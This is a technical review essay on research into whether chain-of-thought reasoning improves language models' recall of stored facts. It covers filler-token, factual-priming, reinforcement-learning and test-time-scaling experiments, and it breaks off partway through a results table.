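Training on mathematics seems to improve other abilities unevenly. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 reasoning models by dividing each one's gain on other tasks by its gain on mathematics. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried over more of their gain to other tasks than models trained to imitate written solutions, which often got worse on tasks that need no reasoning. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) found that small models trained on mathematical reasoning fell behind on general tasks, while models given ordinary training on the same mathematical material did not. These losses come from how the models were trained, so they would remain even if a user asked for a brief answer.

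For questions closer to recall, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* reports that turning reasoning on raised most models' accuracy, particularly on FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts. The Microsoft researchers had noted in 2025 that there was a lack of rigorous studies on whether longer reasoning reduces fabrication.

### Reasoning over facts in the prompt

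A model may do better on a knowledge question because it recalled more or because it made better use of what it recalled. Putting the facts in the prompt rules out, or nearly rules out, the first explanation. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using invented facts.

Researchers took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. Some answers can be copied from the text, while others need arithmetic, reasoning about dates or another kind of inference. The researchers then made ten fictitious versions of each document by replacing people, places, numbers and dates with invented ones. They applied rules to keep each version coherent, so that casualties still add up to the stated total and nobody lives for 800 years. A model may already know the answer to a question about the original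 document, but it can rely only on the text when the same question is asked about a fictitious version.

OLMo-3-7B comes in an Instruct version, which answers without a long chain-of-thought, and a Think version trained to reason. On the questions that need reasoning, Think beat Instruct by 15.0 points with real documents and by 12.6 with fictitious ones. Nobody had written about the fictitious people and events before, so most of the benefit must come from using supplied facts better, for example by finding the right dates and subtracting them. The extra 2.4 points on real documents may reflect recall, but the two versions differ in their whole post-training, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the reasoning text.

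More effort did not keep helping. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B has three effort settings:

| Effort | Real documents | Fictitious documents |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Medium | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| High | 92.7% | 88.3% |

The fall from medium to high is about 1.6 points on both kinds of document. This is larger than chance would explain, but it amounts to only about 19 of the 1,200 real-document questions. Missing knowledge cannot be the cause, because the model had every fact it needed at each setting, and Tighidet and colleagues do not identify another cause.

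All nine models tested did worse on fictitious documents when the answer depended on the replaced details. Each model lost less accuracy on arithmetic (1.4 to 7.2 points) than on inference that involved neither arithmetic nor dates (7.4 to 15.7). When a model failed on a fictitious reasoning question, it gave the real-world answer only 1 to 3 per cent of the time, so familiar material must make reasoning easier in some way besides letting the model recall the answer. Some models did even worse when about half the details were invented and the rest were real, because the text then contradicted their stored facts about the real names.

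These results suggest that chain-of-thought can help a model check a list of articles against a journals-only rule if the prompt gives each article's venue. They leave open whether it would help the model supply the venues itself.

Some questions ask for information that the document doesn't contain, and the correct response is to abstain. When fictitious documents replaced real ones, OLMo Instruct abstained correctly 4.2 points more often on the reasoning questions, and OLMo Think 5.5 points less often. Most of the other models showed no clear change. If a real document lacks the answer and a model supplies a true one from memory, the response is still scored as wrong.

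## Reasoning switched on and off for stored and unstored facts

Calderon and colleagues tested whether chain-of-thought helps a model recall facts it has stored or compensates for facts it has not stored. They asked 13 models from Google and OpenAI ten questions about each of their 2,150 Wikipedia facts: the two encoding tasks, the four closed-book questions and a multiple-choice version of each closed-book question. Each model answered every question eight times with reasoning and eight times without. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the roughly 4.5 million answers, and a second grader built on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2 per cent of a sample.

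Seven of the 13 are reasoning models, and for these the researchers compared the default setting with a reasoning budget of zero. The other six (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and four sizes of Google's open model Gemma 3) have no such switch, so the researchers asked them to think step by step.

### Five profiles

For example, Wikipedia's article on the Scottish band Love and Money says three former members of Friends Again formed the band with bassist Bobby Paterson. In the encoding tasks, a model reads the article up to Paterson's name and must supply it. The closed-book questions ask who the bassist was or, in reverse, which band Paterson formed with the three others. If the model supplies the name from the article but fails any of the four closed-book questions, the fact counts as encoded but not recalled. If it answers all four correctly once reasoning is on, the fact falls under "recall with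 thinking".

The five profiles, with the percentage of facts in each for four of the models, are:

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall: encoded, known without reasoning | 72.2 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking: encoded, known only with reasoning | 14.9 | 21.5 | 10.3 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure: encoded, not known either way | 10.9 | 12.2 | 19.6 | 31.6 |
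| Inference without encoding: not encoded, known only with reasoning | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure: not encoded, not known either way | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 23.1 |

There is no profile for facts that a model has not encoded but knows without reasoning. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of facts behaved this way in any model, and Calderon and colleagues attributed them to noise.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent of all the facts even though they had encoded them. With reasoning, that share fell to 11 or 12 per cent. Most of the facts they still got wrong were ones they had encoded, about three quarters for GPT-5 and nearly nine tenths for Gemini 3 Pro.

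A model's size mainly affects how many facts it stores. Between the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) and the largest (27 billion), encoding failures fell from 85 to 23 per cent of facts. Recall failures rose from 13 to 32 per cent, because the larger model had stored many more facts that it could then fail to recall.

### How much reasoning recovers

The recovery rate is the share of the facts a model does not know directly that it knows with reasoning. For encoded facts, GPT-5's rate is 21.5 ÷ (21.5 + 12.2), or about 64 per cent. The rate is between 40 and 65 per cent across the seven reasoning models. It is lower for the models that were only told to think step by step, at about 34 per cent for GPT-4.1, 21 per cent for the largest Gemma 3 and 4 per cent for the smallest.

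For facts that the reasoning models had not encoded, the paper's main text gives a recovery rate of 5 to 20 per cent with reasoning, while a figure caption gives 5 to 15 per cent. The summary that Calderon and colleagues published in August 2026 repeats the lower range. The profile shares fit the main text better, since they imply rates of about 19 per cent for GPT-5-mini, 17 for GPT-5, and 4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of these percentages are based on very few facts. Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40 unencoded facts, and reasoning recovered about six of them. The figure for GPT-5-mini is the firmest, with about 68 of some 360 facts recovered.

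Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 facts of this kind and has stored 960 of them. Without reasoning it answers correctly on 660, which leaves 300 that are stored but not recalled. If reasoning recovers 60 per cent of those 300, it adds 180 correct answers. If it also recovers a tenth of the 40 unstored facts, it adds 4 more. The total rises from 660 to 844, and almost all of the gain comes from stored facts. Of the 156 facts the model still does not answer correctly, 120 are stored.

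These gains do not subtract the few facts that a model knows without reasoning but not with it, so 844 slightly overstates what the model would know with reasoning on throughout. Chance also moves facts close to the passing score, since a model that answers correctly four times in eight on one run may manage five on the next. A later experiment gives an idea of the size of this effect. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 4 12B about 5,004 facts a second time without changing anything. Of the facts it had seldom or never got right, 98.9 per cent stayed in the same category, and only 1 in 1,814 became known. In the middle category, where the model was right a quarter to three quarters of the time, only 59.6 per cent stayed. Chance can therefore account for some of the recoveries among borderline facts, but not for a model recovering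 half of everything it had missed.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues used a Wikipedia page's number of visits to estimate how widely known its facts are. GPT-5 had encoded 98.4 per cent of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 90.7 per cent of those from the least visited fifth. The gap in recall was much wider. The next table gives the percentage of encoded facts that each model knew without reasoning, and the percentage it knew once the facts that reasoning recovered are added:

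| Encoded facts | GPT-5, off | GPT-5, with reasoning added | Gemini 3 Pro, off | Gemini 3 Pro, with reasoning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular pages | 77.8 | 93.8 | 82.5 | 93.8 |
| Rare pages | 52.9 | 79.3 | 61.2 | 81.3 |
| Questions in the article's direction | 83.0 | 95.0 | 86.9 | 95.5 |
| Reversed questions | 74.0 | 93.0 | 81.2 | 93.5 |

In the first two rows, a fact has to pass all four closed-book questions. In the last two rows, it has to pass only the two wordings of the question in one direction, so those percentages are higher.

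Reasoning added 26 points for GPT-5 on rare facts and 16 on popular ones. Rare facts gained more because the model had missed more of them without reasoning. Reasoning recovered about 56 per cent of what GPT-5 had missed on rare pages and 72 per cent on popular ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, the shares were 52 and 65 per cent. Encoded facts that appeared rarely in training are therefore harder to recover. GPT-5 recovered a similar share of what it had missed on reversed questions (about 73 per cent) and on the others (71 per cent).

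A model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer when given B and asked for A, a failure known as the reversal curse. One explanation is that the model never stored the link in that direction. Calderon and colleagues argue against this using multiple-choice tests, where GPT-5 scored 90.7 per cent on reversed questions and 86.0 on the others. They reason that a model that can pick the right answer from four must have some trace of the link. However, some of the wrong options may be easy to rule out. Their published example asks which band Paterson formed "with three guys from Friends Again", and one of the wrong options is Friends Again.

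The researchers compared formal and conversational versions of the same questions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect of wording, which leaves the direction of the question as the main obstacle. A request for journal articles on a topic resembles a reversed question, because the user supplies the properties and wants the name. If the resemblance holds, a model could fail to list an article even though it would correctly name the journal when given the article's title, and reasoning would have a fair chance of helping it recall the article.

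### Three explanations for the gain

Reasoning could raise these scores by varying the guesses, by deriving the answer, or by making a stored fact easier to recall. Calderon and colleagues looked for evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

If reasoning only varies the guesses, a model that gave the same wrong answer eight times might give several different answers, two of them right. To check for this, the researchers used each question's eight answers to estimate how likely a fresh set of eight was to contain at least a given share of correct ones. The question passed if that probability was above half. A question answered correctly twice in eight passes when the requirement is one correct answer, because a fresh set would meet it about 90 per cent of the time. It fails when the requirement is seven, which fewer than one set in a thousand would meet. More varied guesses can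 therefore raise the number of questions that pass at low requirements, but they cannot make a model consistently right.

In six of the reasoning models, reasoning raised the count at both low and high requirements, so varied guessing cannot fully explain the gain. When told to think step by step, the three larger Gemma 3 models more often gave at least one right answer but were less often consistently right, as varied guessing would produce. GPT-4.1 gained a little at both low and high requirements. The difference between the reasoning models and the others may mean that better recall requires training for reasoning, but the two groups also differ in size, training data and much else.

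Derivation is harder to rule out. A model that has not stored the fact that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk could still work it out from knowing that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. If derivation explained the gains, reasoning should therefore help with unstored facts too, but it helped with them much less than with stored ones. However, a model that has not stored a fact has probably also stored little else about the subject, which leaves it little to derive the answer from. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this but favour easier recall, because each question asks for one fact that the model has stored, and it is simpler to suppose that the model recalled the answer than that it worked it out.

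That judgement is reasonable, but comparing encoded and unencoded facts cannot settle it. Settling it would take an experiment that varied only whether a fact appeared in training, perhaps with invented people like those Balesni and colleagues used. Experiments on the reasoning text itself, including those by Gekhman and colleagues, test the explanation more directly.

### How far to trust the encoding test

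Whether a fact counts as stored depends on what the model writes when given the article's text. That text has a median length of 100 words, enough to help a model guess a fact it hasn't stored. The researchers tried to prevent this by rejecting answers that the passage gives away, such as South Africa for an airline based in Johannesburg. Raising the passing score from 0.5 to 0.99 also left the strongest models with nearly all the facts counted as stored. The test can also miss a stored fact, which reasoning might later recover. Either error would make the measured difference in recovery smaller than the true one, because lucky guesses add unrecoverable facts to the stored group and missed facts add recoverable ones to the unstored group.

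Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found separate evidence that many wrong answers conceal stored facts. They gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them finish it. On answers at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on three sets of English questions. A random first token made every model less accurate. The correct first token rules out most other answers, so a correction does not prove that the model had stored the fact. To allow for this, the researchers looked at cases where the correct first token was not among the model's likely choices, and compared it with an equally probable wrong token that began the same type of answer. The models continued the correct token with more confidence. Reasoning could also correct most of the errors that the correct first token fixed, which suggests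 that the two methods reach many of the same stored facts.

The treatment of abstentions is a larger gap in Calderon and colleagues' test. They prompt models to respond only with the answer, and the grader puts "I don't know" in a category that does not count towards the score. A model that abstains seven times out of eight on a question gets a perfect score if its one answer is correct and zero if it is wrong. A fact is dropped from the results if the model abstains every time on both questions of a pair, or if every answer is too vague to grade. Together, these made up 1 to 4 per cent of facts for nearly all the models. Leaving out abstentions makes sense for measuring recall, but it means that the experiment gives no wrong-answer rate and cannot show whether reasoning turned some abstentions into errors or some errors into abstentions.

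### Obscure and recent facts

The finding that leading models store almost everything applies to facts that the researchers chose partly because models were likely to have stored them. They took facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, a standard source of training text, and dropped any fact for which a web search turned up several possible answers. Details such as the page numbers of a minor journal article are much less likely to appear often in training text, so the study's strongest result, that errors are mostly failures to recall stored facts, may not hold for them.

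Aijaz and colleagues tested five open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, on more obscure material. They used 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia, each with a question in Arabic and one in English. They sampled eight answers to each question and counted a fact as known if at least three quarters of the answers were correct, and as unknown if fewer than a quarter were. Depending on the model and the language, 67 to 93 per cent of the facts were unknown. Even among the tenth of facts from the most visited pages, each model had at least 58 per cent unknown.

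They ran one model, Gemma 4 12B, on the whole collection with reasoning off and then on. Reasoning made the model slightly more accurate, raising the share of facts it knew from 6.5 to 9.0 per cent in Arabic and from 10.0 to 11.7 per cent in English. These gains are 25 and 17 facts per 1,000, compared with 184 in the worked example, and amount to only 2 or 3 per cent of the facts the model had not known, stored or otherwise. In Arabic, the wrong-answer rate fell from 90.3 to 87.8 per cent and the abstention rate from 1.1 to 0.3 per cent.

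Using a larger model helped more than reasoning did. Without reasoning, the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 got 12.9 per cent of the facts right in Arabic and 17.0 per cent in English. That was 6 or 7 points more than the smaller model, while reasoning added about 2 points. Calderon and colleagues expect future gains to come less from scale and more from better use of what models already store. That may be right for well-covered facts in the strongest models, but the Gemma 4 results suggest that scale matters more for obscure facts in small ones.

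Small model size probably explains part of the weak effect of reasoning. In the Wikipedia experiment, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model also recovered less than 3 per cent of the facts it had not encoded and about 18 per cent of those it had, although it was not trained for reasoning. The largest model in the Arabic study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, reasons by default, but 75 per cent of the Arabic facts were still unknown to it.

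In their Arabic study, Aijaz and colleagues found that neither a direct question nor reasoning usually produces the right answer about obscure facts. They conclude that the unknown facts are missing from the weights, because eight attempts never produced the right answer for 91 to 98 per cent of them, but this does not follow. Calderon and colleagues' results show that a model can fail a direct question about a fact that it reproduces when given the article, and the Arabic study did not test for this. Its grading, which compared answers with a list of accepted names, also rejected some correct answers, so the reported shares of unknown facts are somewhat too high.

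If an event took place after the training text was collected, a model's weights can hold only what earlier text made predictable about it. For an article published last month, a model using chain-of-thought can at best suggest a likely journal by recalling where the same group usually publishes. Turning reasoning on is therefore likely to help with unusual questions about famous subjects, but for recent or obscure details the model needs a document or a search engine.

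## Why reasoning helps recall: experiments on the reasoning text

Models recall stored facts better with reasoning on than off, but that comparison does not show what in the reasoning text helps. The cause could be the text's length, the facts the model writes in it, or a plan that splits the question into parts. Gekhman and colleagues tested these explanations by replacing a model's reasoning with other text and letting the model answer from there.

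The experiments used questions that mostly need a single fact, so that splitting a question into parts would help little. A thousand came from SimpleQA Verified and another thousand from EntityQuestions, a collection of short questions about named people and things. The EntityQuestions sample covered four types: which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, who wrote a work, and whom a person married. These questions have clear answers, and the very large number of possible answers makes lucky guesses rare. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Qwen3-32B answered the questions with reasoning on and with it off.

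### Answers within reach

Gekhman and colleagues measured pass@*k*, the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

An answer that a model gives once in 100 attempts on average has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts, compared with 1 per cent for an answer it gives once in 10,000.

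They prefer this measure to plain accuracy because accuracy can rise even when the model produces no new correct answers. If reasoning only makes a model more likely to give a correct answer that it already gave one time in five, accuracy rises but pass@100 hardly changes. Pass@100 also rises when reasoning produces correct answers that the model almost never gave without it. Earlier studies of mathematics and code, which typically compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, usually found gains only at small *k*.

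Reasoning raised pass@*k* for all three models on both sets of factual questions, and the gap remained at 100 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6 to about 28 per cent on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7 to about 57 per cent on EntityQuestions. The minority of questions that need several steps gained no more than the rest, so splitting questions into parts explains little of the improvement.

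Pass@*k* can overstate what a model knows because it rewards varied guessing. A model that chooses at random among 20 plausible years will hit the right one in 100 attempts more than 99 per cent of the time. SimpleQA Verified includes questions about years, so some of the gain there could come from reasoning merely making the guesses more varied. EntityQuestions is less exposed to this problem, and Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning also makes most reasoning models more consistently right, which counts against this explanation too.

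Part of Qwen3-32B's gap between reasoning on and off may come from its sampling settings. Gekhman and colleagues used the developer's recommended settings, which restrict each token to the most likely candidates that together hold 80 per cent of the probability with reasoning off, and 95 per cent with it on. The tighter limit removes unlikely answers, which are the ones that matter at 100 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran under the same settings in both modes.

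### Reasoning text with no content

A language model runs one full pass through its layers for every token it processes, and later passes can use the results of earlier ones. A direct answer leaves only a few passes between the question and the reply. A thousand tokens of reasoning add a thousand passes, regardless of their content. Gekhman and colleagues call the possible benefit of these extra passes a computational buffer.

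The test replaced the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for each question with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and the model then answered. Accuracy was 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 20.6 per cent with reasoning off, and 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions, compared with 45.7 per cent. Filler therefore reproduced most of the improvement that real reasoning brings on a single attempt.

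When the researchers fixed the filler at various lengths, its benefit declined beyond about 2,048 tokens. They also combined the gains at every value of *k* into one score, on which real reasoning stayed well ahead of filler at all lengths. Length alone therefore does not explain all of the benefit of reasoning, particularly for the answers that appear only after many attempts.

In one of their examples, the question was what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. The model answered 2019 with reasoning off and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning on. The reasoning text contained only a restatement of the question and a plan to run a search. Long filler text in place of the reasoning also led to 2018, while a single short piece of filler led to a wrong answer. The short filler serves as a control, because inserting any text there also puts the model into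 its reasoning mode, which could improve answers by itself. A one-year difference on one question is weak evidence, and the scores across all the questions are stronger evidence.

The result fits the theory. The filler "Let me think." contains no information about Pennington or anyone else, so when it corrects an answer, the information must already have been in the weights. Those questions were compute-limited, even though they look like pure tests of memory.

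Earlier researchers, including the team that introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, had tried filler and found no effect. Gekhman and colleagues wondered whether models now learn to use the extra passes because developers train them to reason. Such training seems unnecessary, since *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports gains from filler in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two open models whose developers did not use reinforcement learning to teach them chain-of-thought. The tasks were short sums, small systems of equations and questions that require combining two facts. Filler helped when it came between the question and the answer but had no effect when it came before the question. The buffer explanation predicts this, because a model reads from left to right and cannot work on a question that has not yet appeared.

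The effect also depends on the filler and the size of the model. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 points on MMLU and on the ARC science questions, mostly in smaller models. Full stops and line breaks worked well in one small model, but more than 64 copies of a padding symbol severely lowered accuracy in three of the four models. All these tasks involve calculation, combination or multiple choice. The evidence on recalling a single fact without answer options comes mainly from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

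### Related facts as a way to the answer

Gekhman and colleagues read the reasoning that models wrote for simple questions and found that it mostly listed facts related to the topic, with few chains of deduction. In people, thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to retrieve, which psychologists call "spreading activation". Gekhman and colleagues call the similar effect in models "factual priming".

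Testing this required a list of the related facts without the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted every concrete, self-contained statement from the reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash deleted any that only repeated the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro then deleted statements that linked an answer to the question, once for the correct answer and once for the answer the model had given. Without this last step, the list might have contained the answer.

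In one version, the researchers put the list of remaining facts where the model's reasoning would normally go. In the other, they switched reasoning off and put the list in the prompt. Each version had a control that replaced the facts with meaningless text of similar length, so that the extra passes alone could not explain any advantage.

The facts did much better than the meaningless text in both versions, and they helped even with reasoning off. They worked better in the reasoning than in the prompt. On EntityQuestions, a short list of facts in the reasoning did as well as the model's full reasoning, with far less computation.

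A question about the tenth king of Nepal illustrates the procedure. With reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed ten kings and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The extraction step removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and left the other nine. With reasoning off again, the model named Birendra when the prompt included those nine, but named Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king, when the prompt included filler of the same length instead.

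This example is tidier than most because an ordered list of nine kings shows the model where to continue and excludes nine wrong names. Facts about a musician's career don't point to a record label in the same way. In any example, the answer could also remain in the list in some other form. Gekhman and colleagues addressed this with a stricter filter that deleted every fact mentioning the answer. The shorter lists helped less than the full ones but considerably more than meaningless text, so most of the evidence for priming still holds.

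The experiment doesn't show whether the related facts help the model retrieve an answer it has stored or let it infer one it never stored. Only inference could help when a request goes beyond what the model has stored.

### False facts along the way

The related facts come from the model itself, so some of them are wrong. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each one with a search engine, using 100 reasoning texts per question. They set aside texts that contained no facts or that the checker could not settle, and compared the rest:

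| Question set | Correct answers when all facts were true | Correct answers when at least one was false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions could produce this pattern without any influence of the false facts on the answer, since a model that knows little about a subject will get both the related facts and the answer wrong. The checker's instructions make the problem worse. They told it to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no supporting evidence, which penalises true statements about obscure subjects. (The researchers verified 20 of its verdicts by hand and found all of them accurate, but 20 is a small sample.)

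The researchers therefore also compared texts within each question. They kept questions with at least ten texts of each kind and dropped those the model always got right or always got wrong. For each remaining question, they plotted the share of correct answers after false facts against the share after true facts only. A line fitted to the points had a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, where 1 would mean no difference. The effect within a question is thus much smaller than the raw gap in the table, and most of that gap on EntityQuestions probably reflects question difficulty. Even the smaller effect is uncertain, because shares based on as few as ten texts are noisy, and this noise can flatten the fitted line to a slope below 1 when there is no real difference.

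Selecting good reasoning brought a modest gain. Keeping only texts that recalled some facts raised expected accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9 to 30.2 per cent, and keeping only texts whose facts were all true raised it to 31.3. On EntityQuestions the figures were 56.9, 58.4 and 59.8. These gains are simulated and rely on a checker with a search engine, which could be used to look up the answer directly. Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding true intermediate facts during training instead, so that the model would need no checker when it answers.

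Reasoning can also make a model lose a correct answer it would otherwise have given. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared five sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning turned 11.7 per cent of all answers from wrong to right and 7.5 per cent from right to wrong, a net gain of 4.2 points. Across the five sizes, the net gain ranged from 3.7 to 6.9 points. Some of the changes in both directions must be due to chance. But the reasoning behind the lost answers often contained remarks such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure", and Wang and colleagues think this second-guessing led the model to abandon a correct first answer.

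In longer reasoning, too, a model can misstate a fact that it gets right when asked separately. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Qwen3-4B, one of them a reasoning model, on 2,500 problems. When the final answer was wrong, a larger model located the faulty step. If that step contained a factual error, the larger model turned the fact into a separate question and put it to the small model, which answered correctly in nearly 70 per cent of these cases. The share may differ for names and dates, because the problems came from a collection that Hu and colleagues also used for training in mathematics. Still, a false statement in a chain-of-thought is poor evidence that the model lacks the fact.

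None of these comparisons proves that a false fact causes a wrong answer, because an earlier error could produce both. Inserting false facts into otherwise identical reasoning would test this more directly, but Gekhman and colleagues did not try it.

### Training a model to recall

If the right text brings out stored facts, models might learn to write better text for that purpose. Ma and Hewitt suspected that reasoning models do not do this by default, because their developers trained them mostly on mathematics and code. They added the words "think step-by-step" to the prompt of four models that already reason. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on TriviaQA, on Natural Questions (questions that people typed into Google) and on MATH, a set of competition problems:

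| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | +1.1 | +1.3 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +1.0 | +0.7 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.2 |

The cue improved recall in every model and lowered mathematics scores in three of the four. Ma and Hewitt conclude that the models already reason as well as they can on mathematics but not on recall. But the differences are small, and only one of the three declines in mathematics was larger than chance would explain. GPT-5.2 was the exception, gaining as much on mathematics as on facts. Switching reasoning off had a much larger effect than the cue, lowering factual accuracy by an average of 6.9 points in the three open models.

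They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA by reinforcement learning. The model received 1 point for an exact answer, half a point if its answer contained the correct one, and nothing otherwise. For comparison, they trained another copy to imitate reasoning texts from the original model that had led to correct answers. Accuracy on new questions, in per cent, was:

| Question set | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
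|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The 9.9-point gain on TriviaQA is equivalent to correcting a quarter of the questions the model had missed. The 0.6-point gain on SimpleQA is equivalent to correcting less than one in a hundred missed questions, and could be due to chance.

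The trained model's reasoning did not look much better to a human reader. Its average length on TriviaQA rose from 94 tokens to 107, and it often just reached the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and then settled on "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model wrote only that the answer was Rudyard Kipling. On a question about the Manuel M. Torres Dam, the trained model considered Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before returning to Mexico, the correct answer.

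The improvement may therefore have little to do with the quality of the reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on models that had to answer without chain-of-thought. Three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters improved by 6 to 11 points on TriviaQA, about as much as Ma and Hewitt's models. They had removed test questions that asked for any fact in the training set, so the models were not just repeating facts from that training.

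Yang and colleagues also measured how accessible each fact was before training, by drawing 128 answers to each question and counting the correct ones. On Natural Questions, training corrected about 52 per cent of the missed questions that had 9 to 16 correct answers among the 128. It also corrected 6 to 13 per cent of those that had none, so even 128 failures don't prove that a fact is missing. With 256 attempts per question, the untrained models came close to the trained ones, so training had mostly made the models favour correct answers they could already produce. Gekhman and colleagues saw no such convergence at 100 attempts when they compared reasoning on with reasoning off. On SimpleQA, where the three models started at 4 to 5 per cent, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of correct answers, which leaves almost nothing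 to reward during training.

When a model writes out its reasoning, rewarding only the final answer also reinforces any false statements that precede a correct answer, because training makes the whole text more likely. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested this with six open models. They extracted false statements from reasoning that had ended in a correct answer, turned each one into a multiple-choice question, and checked how often the model chose the false option before and after the relevant stage of training. That share rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points, compared with only 0.2 points for false statements from questions the model had not trained on.

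The models learned retracted false statements about as strongly as the others, with a difference of at most 0.18 points in any model. In Atmakuru and Goyal's illustration of a retraction, a model suggests that Mount Everest is in Arizona, rejects the idea and answers the question correctly. Proposing and rejecting ideas is useful in mathematics, where the final check removes the error, but here the rejected idea still affects the weights. After the training, the models also chose "none of the above" less often, by 7.2 points on average. Choosing a false option from a list is easier than volunteering it, so false answers to ordinary questions may rise less.

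### When the needed fact is absent

None of these experiments isolates questions whose answers the model never stored, so any conclusion about those questions is an inference. Filler adds computation but no information, so extra length should not help with an arbitrary fact the model never stored. Calderon and colleagues found a low recovery rate for unencoded facts, which is consistent with this.

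Related facts might still help a little by narrowing the choice, as a paper's topic narrows the list of likely journals, but a wrong guess could also look more convincing after several true statements. On SimpleQA Verified, nearly three in five of the reasoning texts whose facts were all true did not end in a correct answer. In some of these, the model may have recalled the surrounding facts without ever having stored the one requested, but the audit doesn't show which ones.

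False intermediate statements are probably more common in this situation too, since a model that lacks the central fact is likely to lack related facts and so must guess more of what it writes. Searching for the answer through several guesses, as the trained model did with the dam, works only if the model can identify the right one. If no correct answer is stored, the reward scheme that Ma and Hewitt used still favours ending with a guess. Researchers could test these inferences by sorting questions with Calderon and colleagues' encoding test and then repeating the filler and related-fact experiments on each group.

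## More reasoning and less on factual questions

The experiments with filler and related facts changed the content of the reasoning, but a user can usually change only its length. Zhao, Hooi and Ng tested the effect of length in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They gave closed-book questions to 14 reasoning models, all from 2025, and varied how much the models reasoned.

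They took 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflects what people commonly want to know, and all 824 from FRAMES. FRAMES questions usually take several steps. To answer "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?", for example, a model has to recall that Picasso died in 1973 before it can name *The Dark Side of the Moon*. SimpleQA mostly tests one fact at a time, so it requires less reasoning.

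The researchers prompted the models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to write "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80 per cent of the questions, so the researchers dropped the instruction for those two. They also tried dropping it for some of the other models on SimpleQA. Without it, the wrong-answer rate was above 90 per cent for the open model Qwen3-8B and above 70 per cent for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

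### Some reasoning against none

Six of the models can run with reasoning off, or at a minimal setting that produces almost no reasoning text. The researchers compared this with a modest amount of reasoning, which averaged between about 200 and 1,000 tokens per question. The results for four of the models, in per cent of all questions, were:

| Model and test | Correct, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Abstained, off → on |
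|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SimpleQA | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | 14.6 → 64.9 | 10.4 → 15.4 | 75.0 → 19.7 |
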